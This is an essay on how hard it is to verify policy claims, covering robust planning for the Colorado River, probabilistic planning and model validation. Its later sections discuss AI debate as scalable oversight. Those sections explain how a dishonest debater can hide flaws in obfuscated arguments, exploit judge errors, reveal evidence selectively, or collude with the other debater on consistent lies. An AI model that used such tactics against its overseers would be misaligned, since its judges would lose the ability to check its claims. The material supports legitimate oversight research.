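A robust claim has the form "there is a policy such that for all models, the check succeeds". Even if the state names the policy, the check must still succeed for every model. Thirty yes-or-no assumptions can be combined in 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 ways. At one second per combination, checking a single policy would take 34 years.

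If each assumption affects the gain in a known direction, whatever values the others take, the verifier needs to check only once, with all 30 set to their worst values. Interactions between assumptions can prevent this. For example, high energy prices make each installed kit more valuable, but they may also persuade households to buy new windows, which makes the kits useless. Whether high prices are the worst case then depends on how many people can afford new windows.

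*The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (Poss, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows how a claim's structure affects the difficulty of checking it. The paper classifies claims of the form "there is a decision x such that for every u, certain linear inequalities hold", where u stands for the unknown facts and linear inequalities limit both x and u. If x and u can vary continuously, the problem is in P, because linear programming can find the worst u without listing every possibility. If u has to consist of whole numbers, as with yes-or-no assumptions, the problem becomes coNP-complete. If both x and u have to consist of whole numbers, it is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

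If the planner can react, the claim gains another "there is". Northland might open more advice offices if few households install the kits, so its claim would be that there is a mailing such that, for every response, there is an affordable follow-up. Poss and colleagues report that problems of this form are complete for the third level when all the numbers are whole and limited in size. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) adds over 70 problems that are complete for the second or third level. A compact integer program, a standard tool for planning problems, can't express such problems unless levels of the hierarchy coincide.

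Poss and colleagues also consider cases where the decision changes which facts are possible, as when people adapt to a policy. Some versions of this problem without limits on the size of the numbers are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance. They note that practical problems usually have such limits, so the result mainly concerns the general form.

Random sampling helps much more with weighted claims than with robust ones. If all combinations of the 30 assumptions are equally likely, 10,000 random combinations are enough to estimate a policy's success rate to within about one percentage point. But if exactly one combination is fatal, the same sample has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it.

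### Robust planning on the Colorado River

Robust decision making (RDM), developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation, is a practical approach to this problem. As RAND describes it, analysts and the people involved first frame the decision, then simulate each strategy in many possible futures. They look for the conditions in which each strategy fails and compare the trade-offs. They can then revise the strategies and repeat the process.

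The US Bureau of Reclamation uses closely related methods to plan how it will operate Lake Powell and Lake Mead, two large reservoirs on the Colorado River, after 2026. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes streamflow beyond the near term as deeply uncertain. A robustness analysis measures how well each set of operating rules meets the Bureau's goals across a wide range of streamflows, and a vulnerability analysis then identifies the streamflows under which the rules are likely to fail. The planners simulated each set of rules on 400 possible sequences of streamflow, according to an abstract published by RiverWare (2026), whose modelling software they use.

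One measure of failure is the share of traces in which Lake Powell falls below 3,490 feet, the minimum level for generating power. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) uses this example while explaining that probabilistic risk analysis has limitations under deep uncertainty. One limitation is that the result depends on which traces the analysts include. If a set of rules fails in 80 dry traces out of 400, its failure rate is 20%. If the analysts add another 80 equally dry traces, the rate rises to 33%, though nothing about the river has changed.

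The planners also can't realistically require a policy to succeed in every future. The Bureau of Reclamation's environmental impact statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilise storage. A strict "for all" test might therefore reject every alternative. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds is more useful, but it supports a weaker claim than the word "robust" suggests.

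The 400 traces also don't cover every possible future. If they were chosen at random, there would be a 67% chance that they all missed a failure that occurs in one future in a thousand. The planners chose theirs systematically, which helps only with the extremes they thought of. Water demand is also uncertain, so the Bureau of Reclamation's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) separately tests how robustness changes under other assumptions about demand in the river's Upper Basin.

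The alternatives came out of two and a half years of consultation with interested parties, according to the Bureau of Reclamation. The consultation makes it less likely that an obvious option was left out, but simulation cannot show that the best alternative is better than a policy nobody proposed.

### Games against nature

Even if everyone accepts one model, including its probabilities, finding out whether a good plan exists can still be hard when decisions alternate with chance events. Christos Papadimitriou studied such problems in 1985 as "games against nature". *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes them as follows. A player who says that the answer to a question is "yes" makes a move, nature responds by tossing coins, and this repeats for a polynomial number of rounds. A referee then quickly checks whether the player won. The answer is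 "yes" if the player's best strategy wins with probability at least one half.

Papadimitriou proved that these games capture exactly the problems in PSPACE. By this measure, planning against chance is as hard as planning against a skilled opponent, even though random events aren't chosen to defeat the planner.

For example, suppose Northland decides every year whether to mail kits, and the following winter is equally likely to be cold or mild. Over 15 years, there are 2³⁰ possible courses of events, again about a billion. A plan that responds to all the previous winters needs a separate instruction for each possible sequence of past winters, or 32,767 instructions. Over 30 years, it needs more than a billion, which is much too long for a practical certificate.

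The calculation is easy if only a few facts about the past matter. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of building a sandcastle. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Digging a moat works half the time, and a failed attempt at the castle destroys an existing moat half the time. With two actions, the best plan is to try the castle twice, which succeeds 44% of the time. With three, the best plan is to try the castle every time, which succeeds 57.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% for digging first and then trying twice. So a plan that succeeds with probability above one half exists for three actions but not for two.

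This beach has only four possible situations, since the moat and the castle can each exist or not. A computer could work backwards from the last action to find the best plan, even one with thousands of actions. But a model with 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible situations, even if its rules fit on a few pages.

For models written compactly in this way, Littman and colleagues show that evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is complete for the class PP. A typical PP question is whether at least half of the possible yes-or-no assignments satisfy a formula. Deciding whether a good plan of limited length exists is complete for NPᴾᴾ, the class of problems that can be solved by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP calculation. A short plan is a certificate much like those in NP, but the verifier may have to do an enormous count to confirm that it works.

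In practice, simulating a given plan 10,000 times would estimate its chance of success to within about one percentage point, which is enough unless that chance is very close to the threshold. Approximating how well the best possible plan would do is much harder. Feigenbaum describes games built so that the best strategy either always wins or almost always loses. If P differs from PSPACE, no fast algorithm can distinguish these two cases in general.

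These results concern the worst case, and problems that are harder in the worst case can take less work in practice. Littman (1999), in *Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability*, ran one algorithm on random formulas with 20 variables. Pure counting problems, which belong to PP, were the hardest, ahead of alternating problems that can be PSPACE-complete. One likely reason is that the algorithm can skip the remaining options in a choice once it finds one that is good enough, but usually has to work through both results of a coin toss.

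### Can anyone verify the model itself?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that models of natural systems cannot be verified. They were concerned about the use of such models in policy, including in claims about a proposed nuclear-waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They expected the same limits to apply to many economic models.

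Their argument begins with the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because its conclusion depends only on the stated premises and rules. One of their examples of an open system is a promise to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the person goes out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere, but it left out circumstances that turned out to matter. Groundwater models are also open, since their inputs are only partly known and even the measurements rest on assumptions. Parts of the mathematics can be verified, but this doesn't verify the model that uses them.

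If a model's prediction fails, something in the model is wrong, but it may be unclear what. If the prediction succeeds, other models may fit equally well, or two errors may cancel out. Models A and B both predict the pilot's 50%, so we can't use the pilot average to decide which is right. Concluding that A is true because it correctly predicted 50% would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

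Holding back some of the data for testing doesn't fully solve this. Oreskes and colleagues report that modellers often tune a model on one part of the data, find that it fits the other part poorly, and adjust it again, so the test data ends up being used for tuning too. They conclude that observations can't verify a model but can confirm it to some degree, especially if they are numerous and diverse. They still consider models useful for answering "what if" questions and for showing where more data would help most.

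One could reply that this standard is too high, because nobody can prove that a bridge will stand either. Oreskes and colleagues quote a group of hydrologists who want "engineering confidence" rather than certainty. They call this view commendably honest, but expect the public to react to it very differently than to a "verified" model. To that extent the disagreement is about words, though the words matter when an agency uses them to justify a decision.

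Many modellers instead define validity relative to a purpose. To decide whether to mail the kits to everyone, Northland only needs to know whether e is above 0.4. A model that predicts 0.6 and is never wrong by more than 0.1 would be good enough, even if it misrepresents why people install the kits. Oreskes and colleagues object that someone still has to decide what is good enough. For Yucca Mountain, a model adequate for showing compliance with the regulations is adequate for safety only if the regulations are adequate too. Rykiel (1996) found the literature on ecological models similarly divided, with some authors calling validation essential, others calling it impossible, and others saying that models can only be invalidated.

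The logical argument is a good reason to avoid the word "verified", but it applies to every empirical theory, so it can't help us decide how much to trust any particular one. The point about several models fitting the same data is more useful. It matters most when the policy will operate in conditions that the data barely cover, such as a state where most households live far from an advice office.

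### Disputes that data can and cannot settle

Northland may already be able to choose between A and B. If the pilot's organisers recorded installations by town, they can compare towns with and without an office. Rates near 70% with an office and 20% without one would count strongly against A, and rates near 50% in both groups would count against B. The existing pilot can't test the causal assumption that opening more offices would raise the rate elsewhere, because the offices may be in towns with keener residents.

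No such data would settle a disagreement about values. Suppose both sides agree that e will be 0.45, so the kits produce a net gain of $12.5 million. A critic may still count each dollar saved as worth only 80 cents, because most of the savings go to well-off homeowners. By that measure the benefit is $90 million and the policy loses $10 million. A simple test for this kind of dispute is whether it would remain if both sides accepted the same predictions. Governments sometimes impose an answer, for instance through official budget scoring or fixed rules for cost-benefit analysis. This makes verdicts comparable but doesn't show that the rules are right.

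Scoring forecasts against outcomes can settle a dispute about what will happen. If A's supporters predict that 50% of households will install the kits, B's supporters predict 30%, and 31% do, the forecast from B's supporters was clearly more accurate.

Past models have often done badly on such tests. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models with what happened later, and none of the models had predicted accurately. Some were based on a wrong picture of the system, others did not account for later changes, and several had been calibrated on records too short to show how much conditions could vary. Five studies is a small sample, but the results are more worrying than the logical argument because they show models failing where they could have been right.

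A single result is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. If a forecaster's "70%" events really happen only half the time, there is still a 17% chance that at least seven out of ten will happen. With 100 independent forecasts, requiring at least 60 of the events to happen would reject that forecaster about 97% of the time and pass an accurate one about 99% of the time. However, there are rarely a hundred policies of the same kind to test.

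Even an accurate forecast of installations doesn't show how much the kits saved, because some households would have sealed their windows anyway. It also doesn't prove B's explanation, since a mild winter could have produced the same 31%. And if the state decides not to mail the kits because of B's forecast, nobody will find out how many households would have installed them.

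## How debate extends what a limited judge can check

In the dispute over Northland's heating kits, the pilot report looked convincing until somebody asked how many of the pilot towns had an energy-advice office. A voter who read only the report might never have thought to ask that. Debate gives an opponent a reason to ask it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Complexity theory can be used to work out how much harder the questions can get before the judge can no longer judge them correctly, at least if both debaters play perfectly.

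In the basic game, two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks one winner, so the other loses. Nobody assigns them sides, so they may give the same answer.

### The ladder from P to PSPACE

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement can reverse the verdict, and each adds a quantifier ("there is" or "for all") to the condition under which Alice deserves to win.

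| What the judge hears | Alice should win if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | The judge's own check succeeds | P |
| One statement by Alice | There is a statement that passes the check | NP |
| One statement by Alice and one objection by Bob | There is a statement that passes whatever Bob objects | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| A fixed number n of statements | The same with n alternations | Level n |
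| A number of statements that grows with the question | The same with a growing number of alternations | PSPACE |

Even a single objection greatly extends what the judge can check. Alice's claim that no other wage schedule does more for low earners has no short certificate in general. But if a better schedule exists, Bob can name it, and the judge only has to compare the two. If Bob can't name one, that is good evidence for Alice's schedule, provided Bob is good at finding alternatives.

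The theorem of Irving and colleagues covers the last row. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer when both sides play optimally. The proof is short because it relies on the textbook result that every PSPACE question can be rewritten as "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃, and so on, such that a quick check succeeds". Alice chooses the values after each "there is", and Bob chooses the others. If the statement is true, Alice by definition has a good first choice and another good choice after any reply by Bob, so she can force the check to succeed. If the statement is false, Bob can force the check to fail.

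The judge hears only a small part of the full argument. With ten possible statements at each of 20 turns, there are 10²⁰ possible debates, and the judge hears one. That debate is informative because each side chose the statements that best supported its case. For the same reason, a debater who changes course has lost. Suppose Alice proposes Alaska and her opponent answers "Bali". If she then says "wait, no, Hawaii", she concedes that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

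Complexity theorists studied such contests long before anyone applied them to AI. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) traces the question to a 1981 paper by Chandra and colleagues.

### Halving a false count

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half again.

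1. Alice says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second number.
2. She says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob again disputes the second.
3. She says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the second.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. Bob disputes 15.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If she had put her extra prime somewhere else, Bob would have found it there. If she had claimed six, every number she gave could have been right, and Bob would have had no error to point out. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge does 100 additions and tests one number.

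Halving also works for a long calculation. Alice states what is in the computer's memory halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. After 40 rounds, they have narrowed a trillion steps down to one. The textbook result behind the theorem uses the same idea, with "there is" expressing Alice's choice of midpoint and "for all" expressing Bob's choice of half.

Some societal claims fit this protocol well. Suppose Northland has a register of 1,048,576 households and claims that 412,000 of them have installed a heating kit. An opponent who thinks the number is too high can narrow the dispute from the whole register to a single address in 20 rounds, and an inspector then visits that house. An inspector who visited houses at random would need about 20,000 visits to tell 412,000 from 400,000 with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

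The exact claim is fragile, though, because the opponent can win by finding one house the state is wrong about, even if 411,999 households really have installed a kit. The state would do better to claim "at least 400,000". It can then leave out the 12,000 houses it is least sure of and still defend every number it gives.

### Cross-examination

In a halving debate, the judge has to follow every round. Cross-examination avoids this by having one debater write out the whole calculation and the other point to a single mistake. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little the judge then has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits, counting both the input and the debate, that the judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well.

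Suppose the calculation has s elementary steps, each combining two bits into one, and Alice says the final result is 0. She writes down the result of every step. Bob then names a step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points to the final result if Alice wrote a 1 there. The judge reads the step's number, which takes log₂(s) bits, then Alice's result for that step and its two inputs, which take three more. For a million steps, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

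This works because a wrong final result requires at least one wrong step. A judge who checked one of the million steps at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a single mistake. Random checks are therefore nearly useless here, unlike in a ballot audit, and the judge needs somebody to point to the mistake.

An even simpler protocol works if the claim is a rule made of "and" and "or". Say a household qualifies for a kit if it is either poor or elderly, and has either draughty windows or electric heating. Alice claims that a certain household qualifies, and Bob denies it. Bob picks the half of the "and" that he thinks fails, say the one about windows and heating. Alice then picks the part of that "or" that she thinks holds, say the windows. The judge reads these two choices and checks the windows, which is only one of the four facts. A balanced rule with a million facts would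 take 20 choices and one check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the number of bits can't be much smaller. If a judge reads k bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, there are fewer than 2ᵏ places the judge could ever look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge toss coins and be wrong a third of the time saves at most about three bits.

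Their main result extends this to everything that debate can decide. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate, Alice writes out how the judge would reach a verdict on it, and Bob points to a mistake in what she wrote. The number of bits the judge must read then grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This holds for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint that depends only on the input's length.

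Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This seems a little optimistic, because 20 is their lower limit. Their protocol needs three bits more than the logarithm of the size of the judge's calculation. If that size is the square of the input length, the protocol needs 43 bits, which is still tiny.

But checking 23 bits can take a person much longer than one would expect for so little data, because the judge has to know what step 614,203 is and which rule applies to it. Like any check of a calculation, this one can pass even if the model behind the calculation is wrong.

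### Why the provers have to be opponents

Interactive proofs with a single prover also reach PSPACE, and the reason for adding a second prover has to do with human judgement. One-prover proofs turn logic into arithmetic, for instance by replacing "x and y" with the product xy and "not x" with 1 − x. The arithmetic gives the same answers as the logic when x and y are 0 or 1. The verifier then asks about other numbers, such as x = 7 and y = 12, where the product is 84. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so checking a random point will almost certainly expose a lie.

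At the end, the verifier has to evaluate the original check at such a point. Suppose the check is a person's answer to "Is this compensation fair to the family?", where x is 1 if the family rented its home and 0 if it owned it. The person can answer for tenants and owners, but there is no answer for x = 7. Getting one would take a formula for the person's judgement, which nobody has. In a debate, the judge answers only ordinary questions, because the opponent finds the lie. In technical terms, Chen and colleagues say that the debate theorem still holds when the calculation consults an oracle, but the one-prover theorem doesn't.

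The robust calculations described earlier are one exception. Another is Chen and colleagues' one-prover protocol for oracles that are themselves simple polynomials, in which the verifier needs only one query. They point out that any database can be turned into such an oracle. This might be useful for a public register, though the verifier would need a trustworthy way to get the values at the extra points the polynomial adds.

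Competition between the two debaters is important. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but then the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. Chen and colleagues list three requirements for competition and doubt whether they are realistic: the debaters have the right incentives, they are equally able, and one of them tells the truth.

### Debating a public claim

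The theorem guarantees that the honest side can win, but only with a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls the second assumption too strong, and debaters with limited power can encounter arguments whose flaw neither can find. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say experiments must show where this is true. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) starts from the milder premise that the correct side will generally have more and better arguments.

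**A fixed question.** Cross-examination needs a function that the judge and both debaters know. Northland's register comes close to providing one, once somebody has defined "installed". "Was the programme fair?" doesn't provide one, and Bob could object to the definition of fairness as well as to any step that relies on it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody can describe precisely enough to compute. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar point about a newer form of debate. When no perfect answer exists, the theorems guarantee nothing, and the debate could end with any answer.

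The parties can agree on a definition first, but then they have to settle any disagreement about values without the help of the debate.

Debate depends on the judge answering the small question at the end correctly, and a dishonest debater can choose which question that will be. Suppose inspectors consistently mistake a certain kind of old double window for a kit, and 1% of houses have such windows. Alice can add these houses, about 10,000 of them, to her count, and the inspector will side with her whichever one Bob picks. This mistake can inflate the count by only those 10,000 houses. But in an argument where a single wrong step can reverse the conclusion, a judge who is right about 99.9% of a million steps is still wrong about a thousand, and a dishonest debater can put a false step at any of them.

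People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If the judge expects to hear Alice's false claim, Bob's rebuttal may depend on a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge doubts. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training them, or using debate only for questions that people judge well. Majority voting is probably the weakest option, since UK AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated between judges. Limiting debate to questions that people judge well seems safer, if one can find out which questions those are.

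Debate may also help judges check arguments that use terms they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof of several thousand pages, where Alice claims that the first mistake is on page 1,729. The debate then narrows to one inference, and the judge may be able to check its logic without knowing what the words mean. Alice can't keep moving on to new objections, because she has committed to the location of the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expect this approach to leave readers uneasy.

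Many public disputes depend on facts that nobody reveals. For example, if the only evidence of why a minister cancelled a contract is a private conversation, more rounds of debate won't help a judge settle the question.

Even genuine evidence can mislead if the debaters choose what to show. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Two programs had access to the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't fake, to a third program, the judge. The judge received six pixels in total. When the pixels were random, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest program debated a dishonest one, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if its opponent had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% if it didn't have to. Committing to a claim in advance helps here for much the same reason as with the 120 versions of the minimum-wage claim.

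The lies that succeeded were mostly about the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The honest program couldn't show an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line. A similar rule could distort a debate about the job-training programme. If the ministry can present participants who found work, but its critics can't present those who didn't, even a careful judge will get the wrong impression.

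**Debate depends on matched debaters who play well.** If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he can't refute. With AI systems, one can use two copies of the same model, but it is harder to match an industry association with a residents' group that has two volunteers. Speaking first may also be an advantage, but the judge can correct for this by repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed.

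Small mistakes also add up. In the debate over the register, Bob has to point to a wrong half in each of 20 rounds. If only one half is wrong each time and he finds it 95% of the time, he gets through all 20 rounds only 36% of the time. If he finds it 99% of the time, that rises to 82%. Irving and colleagues admit that their hope for debates played nearly as well as possible is "far from a solid argument".

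The theorem also assumes that debaters care about winning, so that each will raise any point that helps its case. But an employers' association and a union might both prefer not to mention workers paid off the books, even when doing so would help one of them win. They will meet again next year, and raising the subject may hurt them more than losing the debate.

### A forecast made of plausible steps

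Forecasts are a further problem because the halving protocol for long calculations works only if each step has one correct result. Suppose both sides accept a simple model of how an $18 minimum wage would affect restaurant employment in Northland, in which employment is equally likely to rise or fall by 2% each year. After ten years, employment will probably be close to where it started, and the chance that it has fallen by more than 10% is about 5.5%.

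Alice opposes the higher minimum wage and forecasts that employment will fall by 18% over ten years. When Bob asks her to justify this, she states what employment will be after five years, and he disputes one of the two halves. They keep halving the period until they reach a single year, in which Alice forecasts a 2% fall. The judge finds this plausible because it happens half the time. The same is true of every other year, so Bob has no false step to point to, and Alice wins with a forecast that has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

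Here Bob could object that ups and downs should partly cancel and Alice's never do. But Alice can hide the pattern better. Suppose employment falls in years when fuel prices and tourist numbers move in the same direction. Alice can give both series five rises and five falls, so that each looks ordinary on its own. The only odd thing is that they match in all ten years, which again has a probability of 1 in 1,024. With 40 such factors, Bob would have to check 780 pairs, and the pattern might involve more than two factors. Irving and colleagues don't believe there is always such a telltale sign.

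Bob could instead present his own series of plausible years, in which employment rises by 22%. This shows that a single story doesn't settle the question, but Bob could use the same reply just as effectively against an honest forecast.

Another remedy is to draw the random events before the debate, with a public seed like the one in Merced. Every step then has one correct result, and Alice can't choose it. In principle, this restores the theorem. Irving and colleagues doubt that realistic debaters could learn to play this game, especially if the system is chaotic. Also, one future drawn at random gives little evidence about which futures are likely.

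It would be better to debate the probability itself, stated as a count of histories. The model has 1,024 equally likely ten-year histories, and employment falls by more than 10% in 56 of them. Suppose Alice claims that it does so in 300. Bob asks how many of these begin with a fall and how many with a rise. The true numbers are 46 and 10, so at least one of Alice's must be too high. Bob picks that one and asks the same question about the second year. After ten rounds they reach a single history, which anyone can check.

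This works for ten coin tosses, but a model with 30 yes-or-no events a year has 2³⁰⁰ possible histories over ten years. Alice and Bob would have to know how many histories end badly in any group that comes up, and the theorem assumes that they know this. Irving and colleagues add that even a debate about the average of a large dataset needs many rounds, and that the judge has to understand how the debaters divide the data.

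### Several lines of evidence

A debate normally follows one line of argument, and a debater can win by finding one flaw in what the opponent said. That rule suits a proof, where every step is necessary, much better than it suits a collection of evidence. Suppose Alice has five studies suggesting that the job-training programme raised earnings, and each of them doubles the odds. If the odds started even, they are now 32 to 1, or 97%. If Bob then shows that one study is worthless, the odds drop only to 16 to 1, or 94%, so Alice shouldn't lose the debate over it. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated.

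The opposite problem is that every study may be sound while the combined odds are wrong. If three of the five studies used the same survey and found the same thing for the same reason, they should count as one, and the odds are 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. To win, Bob has to dispute the multiplication rather than any single study, and the judge has to understand why shared data matters.

Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general. UK AISI likewise lists the independence of evidence as an open problem, because a judge may become overconfident after hearing many points that only look independent.

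### When the right answer is that nobody knows

Northland's shortfall of 6,000 restaurant jobs could easily have been chance, and an honest debater should be able to say so. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who claims ignorance and successfully defends that claim. To win, the opponent would have to produce evidence that settles the matter.

Pleading ignorance risks becoming the best answer to everything, since almost any societal claim is somewhat uncertain. Researchers can measure how often debaters plead ignorance, but it is harder to find out how often they should.

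Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, which makes it easier to notice when a debate has stopped too early. If the judge is still changing sides at the end, the verdict mostly depends on who spoke last.

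## Debates over arguments made of many uncertain pieces of evidence

Bob won the debate about prime numbers because he could always tell which half of the range contained Alice's mistake. Sometimes neither debater can tell where the mistake is. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know she is wrong, because fast tests show that the number isn't prime. But these tests don't reveal the factors. Alice picks a number X and says there is no factor below X, and none between X and the square root of the whole number. Bob knows one of these statements is false. If he could reliably tell which, round after round, he could factor the number, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

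In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which an argument contains an error that neither the judge nor the opponent can feasibly find. The opponent can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument, and the judge would struggle to tell the two situations apart. If an argument needs 1,000 steps and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong, but checking ten steps has only about a 1% chance of finding an error.

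### Hiding a flaw in a long argument

Barnes and Christiano give a method for constructing such arguments that is easy to apply to a societal claim. Suppose payroll records show that Northland's wage rise caused job losses, and Alice claims that it didn't. She makes two statements: most restaurants passed the cost on to their customers, and if they did, no jobs were lost. The first statement is false if most restaurants didn't pass the cost on, and the second is false if they did. Bob knows that jobs were lost, but he may not know whether restaurants raised their prices, so he can't tell which statement is false. Alice then supports each statement with two more of the same kind. After ten rounds she has 1,024 statements, and in the formal version of the method exactly one of them is false.

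The problem came up when people debated physics questions, such as one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but would find the debate questions hard.

Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules to stop several simpler tricks, including exaggerating probabilities. If the right answer is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever came closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored each debater by how much probability they had given to what turned out to be true. With a logarithmic score, the exaggeration gains 0.02 points in those 98% of cases but loses 5.3 points in the other 2%, which lowers the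 debater's average score.

None of the new rules stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments weren't noticeably simpler than obfuscated ones. Some already had about 30 steps with less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final step to side with the honest debater.

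This shows that people can build such arguments, but not how often judges fall for them. The post reports no success rates, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, according to a reply to a reader's question. Bob could also try to convince the judge that the whole argument looks suspicious. But his reasons may come from experience, such as a feeling that this approach gets messy, and such reasons are hard to defend step by step to a layperson.

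Long policy arguments face the same difficulty. An economist who has watched labour markets for decades may be 90% confident in a forecast but unable to write an argument for it that a voter could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough to check. In complexity terms, they conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in MA, a class far below PSPACE. MA is NP with a verifier that may toss coins.

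A commenter on their post doubted that most real arguments fail because of hidden flaws. The commenter argued that in polarised disputes, each side's wrong beliefs support one another, so the two sides would never agree on which steps are valid. That seems right for clashes of worldview, but a budget forecast can contain thousands of steps that both sides would judge the same way, and obfuscation is a real risk there.

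### Writing out the whole argument

One way to prevent obfuscation is cross-examination, in which Alice writes out her whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* shows that this works even if the honest debater has limited computing power, as long as a person could judge every step. Both debaters can predict how a person would judge any step, so an honest Bob can read through the argument until he finds the mistake. For an argument of T steps, this takes him on the order of T log T steps, however powerful Alice is.

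The paper also allows for steps on which people disagree. In its example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because she predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in many such predictions could add up, so the paper assumes that changing the probability of every judgement by at most δ changes the probability of the final verdict by at most Kδ. The number of judgements the protocol needs then grows with K². For an argument of T steps, K can be as large as T, in which case the protocol saves no judgements. Even for K = 1, the stated constants imply about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though constants in such proofs are usually much larger than needed in practice.

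The main limitation is that somebody must be able to write the argument out. This excludes the economist whose confidence comes from experience. It would also exclude opponents who lack the resources to read the result, such as a small residents' group. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the protocol, points out that an AI system's argument may become much longer when a person must be able to judge every step. If the length is squared, 100,000 steps become ten billion. Skipping parts of the text is risky, though. The post gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York state laws. Phrases he carefully placed in them gave him enormous power without the legislators noticing.

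Expanding only the disputed steps would save a lot of work. If an expert's argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 simpler ones, Alice could write out the expert version, let Bob choose a step, and expand only that one. She would write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob may be unable to judge the steps he has to choose from, so Alice could again hide a flaw that neither of them can find.

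The post suggests that Bob test Alice on related problems whose answers he has planted. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes himself and ask her to find them. If she can't, he should put little trust in her statements about where there are no factors. According to the post, this works only in some cases.

### Giving probabilities to sub-claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lets Bob express doubt without locating the mistake. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and says which. She breaks up that sub-claim, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimates are, as long as she named the right direction.

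Suppose Alice has 100 sub-claims that must all be true, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only one percentage point and she earns almost nothing. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error there shrinks to 0.01 percentage points.

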